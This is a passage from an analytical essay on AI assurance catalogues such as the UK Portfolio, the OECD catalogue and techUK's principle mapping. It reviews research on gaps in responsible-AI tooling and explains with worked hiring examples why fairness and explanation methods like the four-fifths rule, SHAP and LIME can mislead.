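Submitters chose the principles for the first case studies. On its submission form, techUK required them to tick every principle to which their technique was "most relevant", but did not ask for a reason. However, CDEI wrote at the launch that "we have mapped these techniques to the principles", and Scott also credits CDEI with the mapping. Both accounts could be right if submitters proposed the labels and staff reviewed them, but CDEI does not explain what rule it applied or how often it changed a submitter's answer. The rule matters because sellers have a reason to tick extra principles, as each label makes their entry appear in another search.

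The OECD originally planned a more informative system, with a field in its 2021 framework to "grade relevance" to each principle. The organisations that made the tools filled it in for seven examples, and rated five of them "highly relevant" to both human-centred values and accountability. Only three of the seven were technical tools. The other four were procedural or educational, and included a certification programme and a Danish educational game about data ethics for small businesses. At least two of the five were therefore procedural or educational, and a grade that doesn't separate these from software doesn't help much with choosing between them.

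The OECD's *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?*, an article introducing the framework, says that the framework helps practitioners work out how well a tool supports the principles, but also that it is not designed to assess a tool's quality. These statements are hard to reconcile. A maker can say that a bias test is about fairness without knowing whether the test works, but nobody can say how well it supports fairness without knowing that.

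The current catalogue is less complete than the framework. Of the 20 newest entries in the OECD's listing in November 2026, three show an objective, the field closest to a principle. The AI Bias Auditing Tool shows none, so a search by fairness may miss it. The OECD's copy of BABL AI's entry, *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, also omits the reasons for the UK labels, so its readers can't see that the argument for contestability is weak.

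### What a label means

One technique can serve several principles, and one principle can need several techniques. A 2020 OECD survey gives some idea of how many principles a catalogue entry is labelled with. Of 75 submissions, 61% concerned transparency and explainability, 60% human-centred values and fairness, 43% accountability, 40% robustness, security and safety, and 29% inclusive growth. These shares add up to 233%, so the average submission had about 2.3 of the five labels. Filtering for fairness would have left 45 of the 75. The submissions included reports and examples of AI in use as well as tools, so the proportions in today's catalogue may differ.

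Spelled out in full, a label means roughly this:

*The technique gives some evidence about some part of the principle in some setting.*

The manager needs to know something much more specific:

*The technique gives enough evidence for this claim about this system in this setting.*

The first statement can be true when the second is false. The evidence may be too weak, or it may come from the wrong setting, such as another employer's applicants. It may also concern a different part of the principle. For example, a manager might run both Holistic AI's platform and the AI Bias Auditing Tool. Both are about fairness, but both compare selection rates, so the manager would have two results for claim (a) and none for claim (b).

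An entry with more principle labels is not necessarily stronger. HTN, a health technology news site, describes a case study in which the testing company Qualitest helped NHS England plan quality assurance for its AI. Qualitest set out where defects could arise at each phase of development, what they might look like and how to prevent them. The case study names all five principles, so it would appear under any principle filter. An organisation that wanted a technique for each principle could cover all five with this one, although a plan for finding defects is not evidence that a given system is free of them.

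A missing label is also hard to interpret, because it might mean that somebody considered the principle and rejected it or that nobody thought of it. For example, Holistic AI's entry lacks the contestability label even though its public summary could help applicants in the way BABL AI describes.

### Filtering by stage of a system's life

The manager could also filter techniques by the stage a system has reached. The Portfolio's search page has no filter for this, but the manager can do it by hand using a table DSIT publishes, which matches its eight types of technique, plus "other ongoing testing", to seven stages.

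| Stage | Types marked, out of nine | Types not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 3 | Certification, bias audit, conformity assessment, impact evaluation, formal verification, performance testing |
| Data gathering and preparation | 4 | Bias audit, conformity assessment, impact evaluation, formal verification, performance testing |
| Modelling and design | 7 | Bias audit, impact evaluation |
| Development | 8 | Impact evaluation |
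| Deployment | 8 | Impact evaluation |
| Live operation and monitoring | 9 | None |
| Retirement | 3 | Impact assessment, certification, bias audit, conformity assessment, formal verification, performance testing |

DSIT marks 42 of the table's 63 cells, or two-thirds. The table is useful to somebody who is still scoping a project, because it rules out six of the nine types. It barely helps the CV-screening company, which has bought a finished system. Filtering by deployment removes only impact evaluation, and filtering by live operation leaves all nine types.

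Some of the marks are also puzzling. A bias audit covers a system's inputs as well as its outputs, yet DSIT doesn't mark it for data gathering or modelling. A developer who followed the table would audit the data only after building the model, when a fault in the data is more expensive to fix. DSIT also marks conformity assessment for live operation, although it defines this as happening before a product reaches the market. DSIT may have had updated versions of a product in mind, but it doesn't explain its marks.

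Even a flawless table of this kind would not easily narrow the list, because the types of technique are so broad. Some sort of compliance audit could make sense at any point in a system's life, and DSIT marks compliance audits for all seven stages. A mark means that a type of technique *can* be used at that stage. For claim (e), that the other claims stay true after an update, the manager also needs to know which checks to repeat and how large an update should trigger them.

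### techUK's mapping

techUK produced a more selective mapping. It covers 13 assurance mechanisms, such as adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to fool or break a system), and 10 standards. For each of the five principles, techUK gives every one of them a "Yes" or a "No". A "Yes" indicates "a strong, direct application". A "No" means that the mechanism is not a primary tool for that principle, though it may still help. This rule is an advance on the Portfolio's labels, since it sets a minimum strength and tells readers how to interpret an absence.

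In the chapters behind the table, techUK's recommendations for fairness are fairness metrics, regular audits, software that detects bias and two standards, including ISO/IEC TR 24027 on bias. It says there are more than 20 fairness metrics and they can conflict. This matters to the manager because claims (a) and (b) need different metrics. But techUK offers no procedure for choosing among the metrics, and they all fall under the same principle.

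For contestability, techUK suggests a separate process for complaints about AI, human review of important decisions, and "algorithmic recourse", which means telling people what they would have to change to get a different result. It lists no standard for this principle. Its example is an online portal that VE3, a technology company, set up so that people could contest a financial firm's AI decisions. When the AI wrongly classed several applicants as high-risk, they used the portal to add context and prompt a review. VE3 doesn't report how many decisions the reviewers changed. Most of techUK's suggestions are ways to provide redress, so to support claim (d), the manager would still have to check that the process works.

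The boundaries between principles are no firmer here than in the Portfolio. techUK puts ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, in its chapter on safety and security, but it also illustrates accountability with MeVitae, a recruitment technology company, under a heading about the company's use of the same standard. An information security certificate may well be evidence that a company is well run, but it is no evidence about whether a recruitment system treats women fairly.

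techUK suggests that organisations with few resources use the table to find mechanisms that serve several principles at once. This is reasonable advice for a small firm writing its first AI policy. For choosing a check it could mislead, because it rewards breadth, and a test that settles claim (b) decisively may earn a single "Yes". techUK does caution that some tools matter a great deal even though they align closely with only one principle. It also invites readers to dispute its labels by email, and in June 2026 techUK described the paper as "an early attempt". The labels are best read as the considered opinions of a trade association.

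### Why organise by principle

Despite these faults, there are good reasons to label techniques by principle. In 2022, firms asked CDEI for a clearer link between assurance and regulation. The government's later consultation on the white paper found strong support for the principles and for using assurance techniques to apply them, according to *How the ‘Introduction to AI assurance’ guide is supporting government’s innovative approach* (2024) by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, as CDEI was later called.

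The principles also give regulators and firms a shared vocabulary. DSIT explains that the UK relies on existing regulators to interpret the principles in their own fields and outline what compliance looks like. A bank, a hospital and an employer answer to different regulators and use different technical methods, but all can present their evidence under the same five headings. The headings also help beginners, who would struggle with a catalogue arranged by statistical method. The HR manager, for example, can search for "fairness" before learning what a selection-rate ratio is.

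Principles also outlast particular tools. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* describes how the organisation updated its 2019 principles for generative AI without replacing the basic set of five. Forty-seven jurisdictions now endorse them. The UK's principles date from the previous government, but the Portfolio's search page still used them in 2026, and techUK has applied them to virtual environments in a second *Ethics in Action* report. One of the newest entries in the OECD's catalogue is a directory that grades the connectors through which AI agents reach outside data and software. A catalogue organised around the tools of 2019 would have had no category for it, but it fits under a broad label such as "robustness, security and safety".

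A list of principles can also remind people of issues they might overlook. A manager worried about bias may not think about appeals until they see "contestability and redress" among the options. techUK similarly says that its table can help organisations find gaps in how they govern AI.

It makes sense to label techniques generously for a first search. A manager loses a few minutes reading about an irrelevant technique, but that is usually better than never learning about a relevant one because a strict rule excluded it. CDEI's stated aim for the mapping was also modest, to "illustrate the potential role" of the techniques.

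### What ranking two techniques would take

The manager's next question is which of the remaining techniques is better, and generous labels can't answer it. Both New York audits have the fairness label, so it gives no reason to prefer either. A mapping that could rank them would need, at a minimum, details like these:

| Detail | BABL AI's audit | Holistic AI's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Claim it supports | The client has tested for bias and somebody manages the risk | Groups pass at similar rates |
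| Kind of evidence | Documents, interviews and samples of the client's tests | Ratios calculated from the system's results |
| How it could miss a fault | The client alters or hides its results | Equal pass rates conceal the rejection of qualified women |

A catalogue would also need a grade for how well each technique supports each claim, on a scale with a written rule for every step. For example, the rule for "strong" might require a study in which the technique found faults of the relevant kind. Someone other than the seller should assign the grade, because each seller would otherwise interpret "strong" to suit itself.

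Somebody should then check that different graders reach the same answer, which CDEI does not report having done for its labels. Raw agreement can be deceptive. Suppose two people each give the fairness label to 60% of entries, but do so at random. They will agree on 52% of entries by luck alone (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

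If the two agree on 60% of entries, kappa is only 0.17, barely better than guessing, while 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.79, which means the labels are fairly consistent. The labels could still be consistently wrong, so agreement alone would not prove that the techniques work.

Even reliable grades might not identify one best audit. Suppose an independent grader rates Holistic AI's audit strong on selection rates and weak on governance, and BABL AI's the other way round. The choice would then depend on what the employer lacks. An employer that has never compared its selection rates would learn more from Holistic AI's audit, while one that has good figures but nobody responsible for acting on them would do better with BABL AI's.

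## Gaps that appear when techniques are sorted in other ways

The choice between the two New York audits depended on what the employer lacked. The HR manager can find that out quickly by sorting the company's existing evidence under the five regulatory principles and seeing which principles have none. But a company can have some evidence under every principle and still know very little about its system.

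### Five ticks and five claims

Suppose the company with the CV-screening system has collected five documents:

- a bias audit from the supplier, which compares selection rates for men and women at other employers (fairness);
- a document explaining how the system scores a CV (transparency and explainability);
- a report by testers who tried to break into the system (safety, security and robustness);
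- a management-system certificate, which attests that the supplier runs its AI work by a recognised set of procedures (accountability and governance);
- the company's own policy on complaints from applicants (contestability and redress).

Every principle has a tick, and every document may be accurate. The result is much worse when the manager goes through the claims instead.

| Claim | Closest document | Evidence |
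|---|---|---|
| (a) The system selects men and women at similar rates | Bias audit | Some, but only from other employers' applicants |
| (b) It treats equally qualified candidates alike | Bias audit | None, because the auditor did not record who was qualified |
| (c) Both hold for this employer's own applicants | None | None |
| (d) Rejected candidates can get a decision reviewed | Complaints policy | A written promise that nobody has tested |
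| (e) All this stays true after an update | Management-system certificate | None about the results after an update |

Some of these documents show less than they appear to. The explanation might state that the system ignores gender, but that would not establish claim (b), because a CV can reveal gender indirectly, for example through membership of a women's football team, and the supplier's description of its system is not a test of it. The certificate may mean that the supplier has a procedure for managing updates. A supplier can follow such a procedure and still release a model that rejects more qualified women than the last one did.

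Sorting the same five documents in another way would have helped to show two gaps. None of the documents covers monitoring the system in use, which points to the gap at claim (e). All the test results come from the supplier, which points to the gap at claim (c).

### Who the tools are for and when they apply

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts published tools by who uses them and which stage of a system's life they address. It covers "responsible AI", which is broader than assurance because it includes ways of building better systems as well as checking them.

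They searched Google Scholar and Scopus for phrases such as "AI assurance" and "responsible AI auditing", and took the top 100 papers for each. After removing duplicates, they had 1,313 papers. Five of these were earlier reviews, whose listed tools they also added. They then dropped papers on unrelated subjects, such as using AI to audit company accounts, which left 416. Inclusion and exclusion rules reduced these to 226 tools.

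The researchers labelled each tool with one or more of nine stages and one or more of six groups of people. The stages run from "value proposition" (deciding whether an AI system is worth building) through work on data and models to deployment and monitoring. The groups are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. In the CV-screening example, the supplier's engineers are developers, the recruiters who receive the system's choices are end users, and the applicants are an affected community. The HR manager is probably closest to a deployer.

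Two of the researchers labelled a small subset independently to see whether they agreed. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, allows for agreement by luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha was 0.883 for stages and 0.824 for groups, so the two labellers disagreed about 12% and 18% as much as chance would predict. That is good agreement for categories this vague. They then labelled the remaining tools individually and discussed doubtful cases.

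They also recorded whether each tool's documentation mentioned any check of its usability or effectiveness. Only 82 of the 226 did, or 36.3%. This figure is generous, because a hypothetical case study counted as a check, as did testing the code or running a pilot. For example, the model card, a short document in which developers describe a model's intended use, performance and limits, qualified because its inventors illustrated it with two hypothetical cases. Outsiders may have since studied some of the other 144 tools, so the figure measures what a prospective user could learn from a tool's own documentation, not how many of the tools work. The researchers give no agreement score for this label, although deciding what counts as a check takes some judgement.

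The shares below are percentages of the 82 tools with some kind of check. They add up to far more than 100% because most tools address several stages.

| Stage | Share of the 82 tools |
|---|---|
| Value proposition | 17.1% |
| Problem formulation | 32.9% |
| Data collection | 50.0% |
| Data processing | 53.7% |
| Statistical modelling | 59.8% |
| Testing | 47.6% |
| Validation | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 23.2% |
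| Monitoring | 26.8% |

The imbalance between groups of people is larger. Of the tools, 78.0% serve developers and 53.7% serve designers, while 18.3% serve leaders, 11.0% serve end users and 9.8% serve affected communities. Kuehnert and colleagues also count deployers as neglected, though they found many tools that serve developers and deployers together.

Calculating the shares from checked tools alone may exaggerate the pattern, because running code is one of the easiest checks to report, and tools for developers are more likely to be code than tools for a board of directors. But the researchers describe a similar imbalance across all 226 tools, so this can't be the whole explanation.

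Some combinations of group and stage have few or no tools. None of the tools checked helps end users say whether a proposed system would be useful to them, and only one, Microsoft's Community Jury, gives affected people a say at that stage. Many of the tools for affected people deal with monitoring, such as a browser extension that tells users who may be targeting them with political advertisements, but only after the targeting has happened.

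The shortage at deployment matters to the HR manager because a fair output can still lead to unfair decisions. Kuehnert and colleagues cite research on a child-abuse hotline, where staff given the same algorithmic output made different decisions. Recruiters could do the same. Suppose 250 women and 250 men apply, the system passes 50 of each, and the recruiter then interviews 20 of the women and 30 of the men. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 1.0 after the system's screening and 0.67 after the recruiter's choices, so an audit of the system alone would not detect the disparity.

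### How the exclusion rules may have shaped the result

Several of the review's selection rules probably excluded material for the groups for which it found few tools. Kuehnert and colleagues excluded high-level guidance without details of implementation, and much advice to executives takes that form. They required tools to have been designed specifically for responsible AI, which rules out ordinary business methods such as a purchasing checklist or a cost-benefit analysis, even though a cost-benefit analysis can effectively lead an executive to reject a doubtful AI project. They also excluded tools that were not publicly available, which rules out any approval process that a company keeps private. Tools for governments and policymakers were outside the review's scope.

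Another rule had the opposite effect by excluding very narrow tools, such as those for one type of model at one stage or for a single method of explanation. Most of these would presumably have been for developers, so including them would have increased the imbalance. The abundance of tools for developers therefore seems real, but the shortage of tools for leaders is less certain.

The definition of a stage also affects the counts. Kuehnert and colleagues recorded the stage that a tool *addresses*, which may differ from the stage at which people use it. They place the model card under statistical modelling because that is what it describes, even though a buyer may read it at deployment. Sorting by time of use would move such documents to later stages and might make deployment seem to have more tools.

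### Where auditors run short

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, combined a count of tools with interviews, because a count alone can't show which tools people find missing. They collected 390 tools for auditing AI, counting checklists and statements of principle as tools. They sorted these by the stage of the audit rather than the stage of the system's life, and interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations.

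| Stage of the audit | Tools | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | 43 | Collecting reports of harm from the public |
| Identifying and managing standards | 184 | Stating principles, working through checklists |
| Transparency infrastructure | 12 | Giving auditors controlled access to a model |
| Collecting data | 42 | Testing a system from outside, for example with invented users |
| Analysing performance | 116 | Measuring accuracy or fairness, explaining outputs |
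| Communicating results | 2 | Turning data into charts |
| Advocacy | 13 | Finding legal precedents, organising campaigns |

Most of the stages with few tools are those that determine whether an audit leads to any action. An auditor can choose from more than a hundred tools for measuring a system, but almost none are designed for explaining the results to the people the system affects. The evidence for this shortage is stronger than an ordinary survey would provide, because Ojewale and colleagues did extra searches in the areas with few tools until they found no new kinds. However, they found mainly English-language, Western tools, and stopped adding to the collection in September 2023.

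A category can contain many tools and still not give auditors what they need. Of the 184 tools for standards, 75 were broad statements of principle or similar documents, and some interviewees found the material in this category too vague to use. Others thought checklists focused too much on fairness. Tools for analysing performance often neglected whether a system works at all and whether people can get a decision changed. Only two of these tools were specifically for qualitative analysis, which the manager needs to judge whether an appeal received a proper hearing.

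The interviews also revealed a gap in tools for working with data. A government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, whether it made sense to combine them, and what to measure. Ojewale and colleagues found no tools designed for managing or processing data in AI audits. Sorting the existing tools could not have revealed this gap, because a researcher is unlikely to create a category for a task that no tool performs.

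The interviewees had trouble choosing tools, too. One official said that assembling a set of open-source tools required "expertise to know what to look for", and Ojewale and colleagues describe tool selection as a major source of uncertainty. In CDEI's survey, by contrast, difficulty in choosing was a low priority in two of the three sectors. Both results may be right, since the interviewees included specialists who knew enough tools to find the choice difficult. They were recruited through professional contacts and referrals, mostly in North America, so their answers are a poor guide to what an HR manager would say.

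### Which gaps recur

Earlier reviews suggest that the gaps found depend on how techniques are sorted. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) reviewed 425 sources and placed tools for developers in a grid of five ethical principles by seven stages. They found the most tools for explaining a model's outputs during testing, and very few for deployment. They suggested that explanation had attracted so much work because it looks like a problem that mathematics can solve. They also criticised the common assumption that a prediction is the same as a decision, a mistake an auditor would make by ignoring the recruiter.

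Ayling and Chapman, in *Putting AI ethics to work* (2021), compared 39 tools published between 2016 and 2020 with established practice in fields such as environmental protection and finance. Nearly all the tools were for self-assessment, and users and affected people had almost no part in applying them or receiving the results. Environmental assessors commonly begin with a baseline study, which records conditions before a project starts, but only one of the 16 AI impact assessments included one. Without a baseline, the HR manager could not tell whether the CV-screening system had made selection more or less fair.

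The latest evidence comes from *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026), which analysed all 938 tools that were in the OECD catalogue in July 2025. For 24 of them, all certification schemes or "trust marks", it also examined which stages they covered and who they were for.

| Review | Deciding whether and what to build | Deployment and afterwards | Affected people |
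|---|---|---|---|
| Morley and colleagues | Some tools | Very few at deployment | Few ways to assess effects on them |
| Ayling and Chapman | Many tools | Some for deployment, few for monitoring | Hardly included |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Not a category | Few for communicating results or advocacy | Few tools for working with them |
| Kuehnert and colleagues | Few tools | Few tools | Very few tools |
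| Papademas and colleagues (trust marks only) | Few | Many | Rarely the intended users |

Only the shortage of tools for affected people appears in every row. The number of tools found for early decisions depends heavily on what the researchers collected. Ayling and Chapman's set contained many questionnaires and impact assessments, which organisations usually use before they build or buy a system. Kuehnert and colleagues drew on academic databases, where technical methods are common. The shortage after deployment also varies, since trust marks concentrate on validation and systems in operation.

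Some of the agreement among these reviews comes from counting the same tools more than once, because Kuehnert and colleagues included the tools from the three earlier reviews in the table. But the general complaint persists. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies from the past half-decade, cites many that found too much emphasis on evaluating models' outputs and too little support for other stages.

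Tools for affected people may be scarce partly because demand for them is low. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports that the ways companies involve these people largely do not match the guidance on responsible AI. If companies rarely consult affected people, few developers will build tools for doing so, and publishing more tools may not change the companies' habits.

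Sorting by principle can also expose gaps, which weakens the case against it. Papademas and colleagues counted the OECD's tools by objective and found that transparency had the most, followed by fairness and robustness. Explainability, digital security and environmental sustainability had far fewer. The UK's labels would hide the shortage of explainability tools because they combine explainability with transparency, but narrower principles would correct this. Papademas and colleagues did not recheck the OECD's labels, so any labelling errors carry over into their counts.

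### What the other sortings hide

Sorting techniques by stage and user also leaves gaps. The nine stages that Kuehnert and colleagues use do not include buying a system, when an employer has the most power to demand evidence. Ayling and Chapman included a category for procurement and found that about a third of the impact assessments dealt with it. A manager looking for help with a purchase could find several options in Ayling and Chapman's review but conclude from Kuehnert and colleagues' review that there were none.

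One tool can also cover several combinations of group and stage. Kuehnert and colleagues give an example of a checked tool for nearly all of the 54 combinations of six groups and nine stages, but the model card alone appears in five. An organisation that set out to cover every combination could therefore do so partly by reusing one document, much as the Qualitest case study could be listed under all five UK principles.

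The boundaries between categories are uncertain too. Kuehnert and colleagues acknowledge that developers often help to formulate the problem and that deployment overlaps with monitoring. Morley and colleagues feared that sorting by stage might discourage people from consulting those affected once a project had passed the "right" stage, even though consulting them late is better than not consulting them at all. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) grades how thoroughly published mechanisms have been evaluated, but describes its grades as interpretive and not a precise ranking.

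Some obstacles do not fit under any stage or user. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) identifies a lack of guidance on dealing with power inside organisations. If the HR manager found that the system rejects qualified women, but a director replied that the company had already signed a three-year contract, another statistical test would not help much.

A small number of tools in a category is also weak evidence that more are needed. Developers may have dozens of overlapping programs for measuring bias, while a company may need only one good procedure for deciding whether to build a system. The reviews show where tools are few, but finding out whether practitioners need more requires asking them, as Ojewale and colleagues did.

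Claim (b) is the hardest case for these alternatives. A comparison of selection rates and a test on equally qualified candidates are both bias tests. The same people can run them at the same stage and on the same system, so sorting by principle, stage or user puts them in the same group. The manager has to check each claim separately to see that one test is missing.

Even the list of five claims omits whether the system can identify good candidates. A system that passed CVs at random would be useless for recruitment, yet it would satisfy claims (a) to (c). On average, it would select men and women at similar rates and treat qualified men and women alike, both in general and among this employer's applicants. Ojewale and colleagues found the same neglect of basic functionality in audit tools.

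### Three kinds of gap

When the manager finds nothing for a claim, the cause could be any of three problems with quite different remedies: no suitable technique exists, one exists but the catalogue doesn't list it, or the techniques the manager already has are sound but don't cover the claim.

If no technique exists, somebody has to develop one. It is difficult to establish that none exists, because a failed search may only mean that the searchers looked in the wrong place or used the wrong words. The evidence for a gap in tools for communicating audit results is fairly good, because Ojewale and colleagues looked specifically for more of them. A company could still have a private tool that no public search would find.

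A technique missing from a catalogue is an easier problem to fix, because its editors can add it. Papademas and colleagues counted what the OECD lists, so a low number for explainability might mean that few such tools exist or that few people submit them. Catalogues are especially likely to miss ordinary methods. Any competent internal auditor could test claim (d) by following a few real appeals, but few people would think to submit this method to a catalogue of AI tools, because it isn't an AI product.

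The manager's five documents mostly illustrate the remaining kind of gap. The bias audit, the security test and the certificate can all be sound and still provide no evidence for claims (b), (c) and (e). Adding entries to the Portfolio would not solve this, because most of the missing techniques are already in a catalogue. FairNow's test with invented CVs would provide evidence for claim (b). The OECD's AI Bias Auditing Tool could compare selection rates among the company's own applicants, which would cover half of claim (c). For claim (e), the manager could repeat these checks after each update, if the supplier has to announce its updates. The manager has to work out this combination alone, because neither catalogue lists the claims that a technique leaves open.

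The other half of claim (c), that the system treats equally qualified real applicants alike, is harder to check because somebody must first decide who was qualified without relying on the system's scores. The company could ask experienced recruiters to grade a sample of CVs with the names removed. But if the recruiters unfairly mark applicants down for the same career breaks as the system does, their grades will match its scores and the check will miss the fault.

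## Checking whether a listed technique measures what it claims

If the recruiters were biased, their grades would measure their opinions rather than the candidates' ability. This is a problem of validity, the degree to which a technique measures what people take it to measure in the setting where they use it. A technique can be valid for one claim but not another. For example, comparing men's and women's selection rates is a valid check on claim (a), but not on claim (b), which concerns equally qualified candidates.

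Catalogues mostly leave readers to check whether a listed technique measures what it claims. In 2023 the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, did some of this checking. It reviewed tools that governments and international bodies publish or promote, looking for methods with known faults.

### What the 38% figure covers

Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, gathered more than 30 tools and related documents from 13 countries and several international organisations, excluding companies' own tools. Eighteen met their definition of an AI governance tool, roughly a practical means of mapping, measuring or managing the risks of AI systems. These included an American accountability framework, Singapore's testing software and the whole OECD catalogue, which counted as one item.

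Kaye and Dixon also reviewed research from 2017 to 2023 on measures of fairness and explainability, and picked three methods that researchers had criticised: the US four-fifths rule for hiring, and two ways of explaining a model's outputs, called SHAP and LIME. They found at least one of the three in seven of the 18 tools (38.9%). They call such uses "off-label", by analogy with prescribing a drug for a purpose that its label doesn't cover. Kaye called them "faulty AI fixes" in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*.

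A tool counted if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated one of the methods. These are very different things, as the seven cases show.

| Tool | Method found | Role in the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's bidding terms for public AI contracts | LIME | A possible way to explain outputs |
| Inter-American Development Bank's data science handbook | Shapley values, the basis of SHAP | Part of a detailed workbook |
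| India's approach document on responsible AI | SHAP, LIME | A mention in the discussion of explainability |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore's Veritas | Four-fifths rule, two fairness toolkits, SHAP, LIME | A reference to the rule; toolkits named as common; a warning about explanation methods |
| Singapore's AI Verify | SHAP, one fairness toolkit | SHAP runs inside the software |
| US Government Accountability Office's framework | One fairness toolkit | An example of guidance to consider |
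| OECD catalogue | 15 entries | Listings |

Only AI Verify clearly runs one of the methods itself. The Monetary Authority warned that explanation techniques "may themselves introduce bias", but Veritas still counts among the seven. The American framework is included because it names IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit. According to the OECD, the toolkit contains over 70 fairness metrics and 10 algorithms for reducing bias. Kaye and Dixon object to one of the algorithms, whose documentation cites research based on the four-fifths threshold.

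The 38% is the share of 18 selected tools in which a reader could come across a criticised method. Kaye and Dixon didn't run the tools or look for bad decisions that resulted from them. They didn't draw the 18 at random, so the figure is weak evidence about governance tools in general. Andrews reported in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that more than a third of the tools had "critical flaws", a much stronger claim than the review established.

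The figure could also understate the use of unsound methods, because Kaye and Dixon looked for only three. A tool that relied on a different one would not have been counted. A smaller problem is that they write that six tools from national governments refer to SHAP or LIME, but their table shows four. None of this weakens the technical case against the methods, which has to be judged separately.

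### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 American federal guidelines on employee selection. An investigator divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure disadvantages a group. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still be unlawful, and a larger one is not always so. In June 2023 the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces American law on job discrimination, described the rule as "a check" for the start of an investigation and warned against relying on it alone.

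Suppose that 200 women and 200 men apply for jobs through the CV-screening system, and that 80 people in each group are qualified.

| | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants selected | 72 of 200 (36%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.90 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 48 of 80 (60%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 24 of 120 (20%) | 16 of 120 (13%) | 1.50 |

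The overall ratio of 0.90 passes comfortably, but the system has rejected 32 qualified women and only 16 qualified men. The ratio is still high because the system also selected more unqualified women than unqualified men, which partly offsets the rejections. A third of the women who reach the recruiter are unqualified, compared with a fifth of the men, so a recruiter could also easily conclude that women are weaker candidates.

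A significance test on the overall rates wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the system favoured neither sex, an overall gap of at least 4 percentage points would still arise by chance about 40% of the time, but a gap of at least 20 points among qualified applicants would arise less than 1% of the time. The manager can find this strong evidence of unequal treatment only by first recording who is qualified.

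Raghavan and Kim, in an article on the rule for the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, discuss statistical significance as one of its limitations. Another is that the ratio depends heavily on what share of people a system selects, which matters a lot outside hiring. Suppose an insurer's system approves 95% of men's claims and 85% of women's. The ratio is 0.89, so the system passes, even though it rejects women's claims three times as often as men's. A ratio of selection rates is a natural summary in hiring, where most applicants expect to be rejected, but it barely reflects the rejections that harm people making insurance claims.

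Raghavan and Kim also discuss outcomes that are not a simple yes or no. The CV-screening system produces scores, and someone has to turn these into "selected" and "rejected" before calculating a ratio. If the auditor counts everyone above the median as selected, women and men could have equal selection rates even though the ten highest scores all belong to men. A recruiter who interviews only the ten highest scorers would then interview no women.

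The choice of groups can hide unfairness too. Researchers use the term "fairness gerrymandering" for a system that seems fair to each broad group but is unfair to a subgroup where two of them overlap. For example, a system might select 50% of Black men and white women but only 20% of Black women and white men. If the four groups are the same size, the selection rate is 35% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants alike. The ratio of selection rates is then 1.0 for both sex and race, even though the rate for Black women is two-fifths of the rate for Black men.

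These problems would matter less if people used the ratio to prompt further questions, as the guidelines intended. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists have treated one part of American discrimination law as the whole. In court, an employer can answer evidence of a disparity by showing that its selection method is related to the job. Software that returns "fair" or "unfair" based on a threshold of 0.8 leaves out that argument.

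Holistic AI's software documentation changes the meaning of the "Four-Fifths Rule" by listing it with a "fair area" from 0.8 to 1.2. The original 1978 rule has no upper limit, because the investigator always divides by the highest selection rate. If a system selects 61% of women and 50% of men, dividing the women's rate by the men's gives 1.22, which is outside the fair area. Under the original rule, the ratio would be 50 ÷ 61, or 0.82, and the system would pass. This discrepancy is small, but calling a ratio "fair" claims much more than the guidelines did for any ratio.

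For the HR manager, the ratio remains a reasonable way to check claim (a). Holistic AI's audits for New York employers are close to the rule's original purpose, so the "off-label" criticism applies less to them than to a bank in Singapore. An employer outside the United States can calculate the same ratio but needs another justification for the threshold.

### SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME are meant to explain why a model gave a particular output. Both work with almost any kind of model, which has helped make them popular.

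SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing credit among the players in a cooperative game. In a CV-screening system, the "players" are features of the CV, such as a degree or a past job:

Shapley value of a feature = average change in the score on adding that feature, over every possible order of adding the features

Suppose the model deducts 12 points from any CV that mentions a women's college or a women's football team, and deducts nothing extra if both appear. One applicant's CV has both. If the analyst adds the college first, the score falls by 12, and adding the team then changes nothing. If the analyst adds the team first, it accounts for all 12 points. Each feature's value is the average over the two orders, (−12 + 0) ÷ 2, or −6.

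The two values add up to the correct total, but neither has an obvious practical meaning. Either feature alone would lower the applicant's score by 12 points, and deleting just one from this CV would not raise it. If the analyst had treated both as a single feature, "signs that the applicant is a woman", its value would have been −12, even though the model would be the same. Kaye and Dixon cite research that criticises SHAP for this dependence on subjective decisions. The dependence could mislead the person who reviews rejected candidates' appeals under claim (d), who might dismiss two deductions of 6 points but investigate one of 12.

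The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values, which adds error to numbers that are already hard to interpret.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) instead makes many randomly altered copies of the CV, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Because the alterations are random, a second run can produce a different explanation of the same decision. The formula may also approximate the model poorly. If a model rejects everyone with a career break longer than six months, a linear formula will wrongly assign a similar effect to each extra month.

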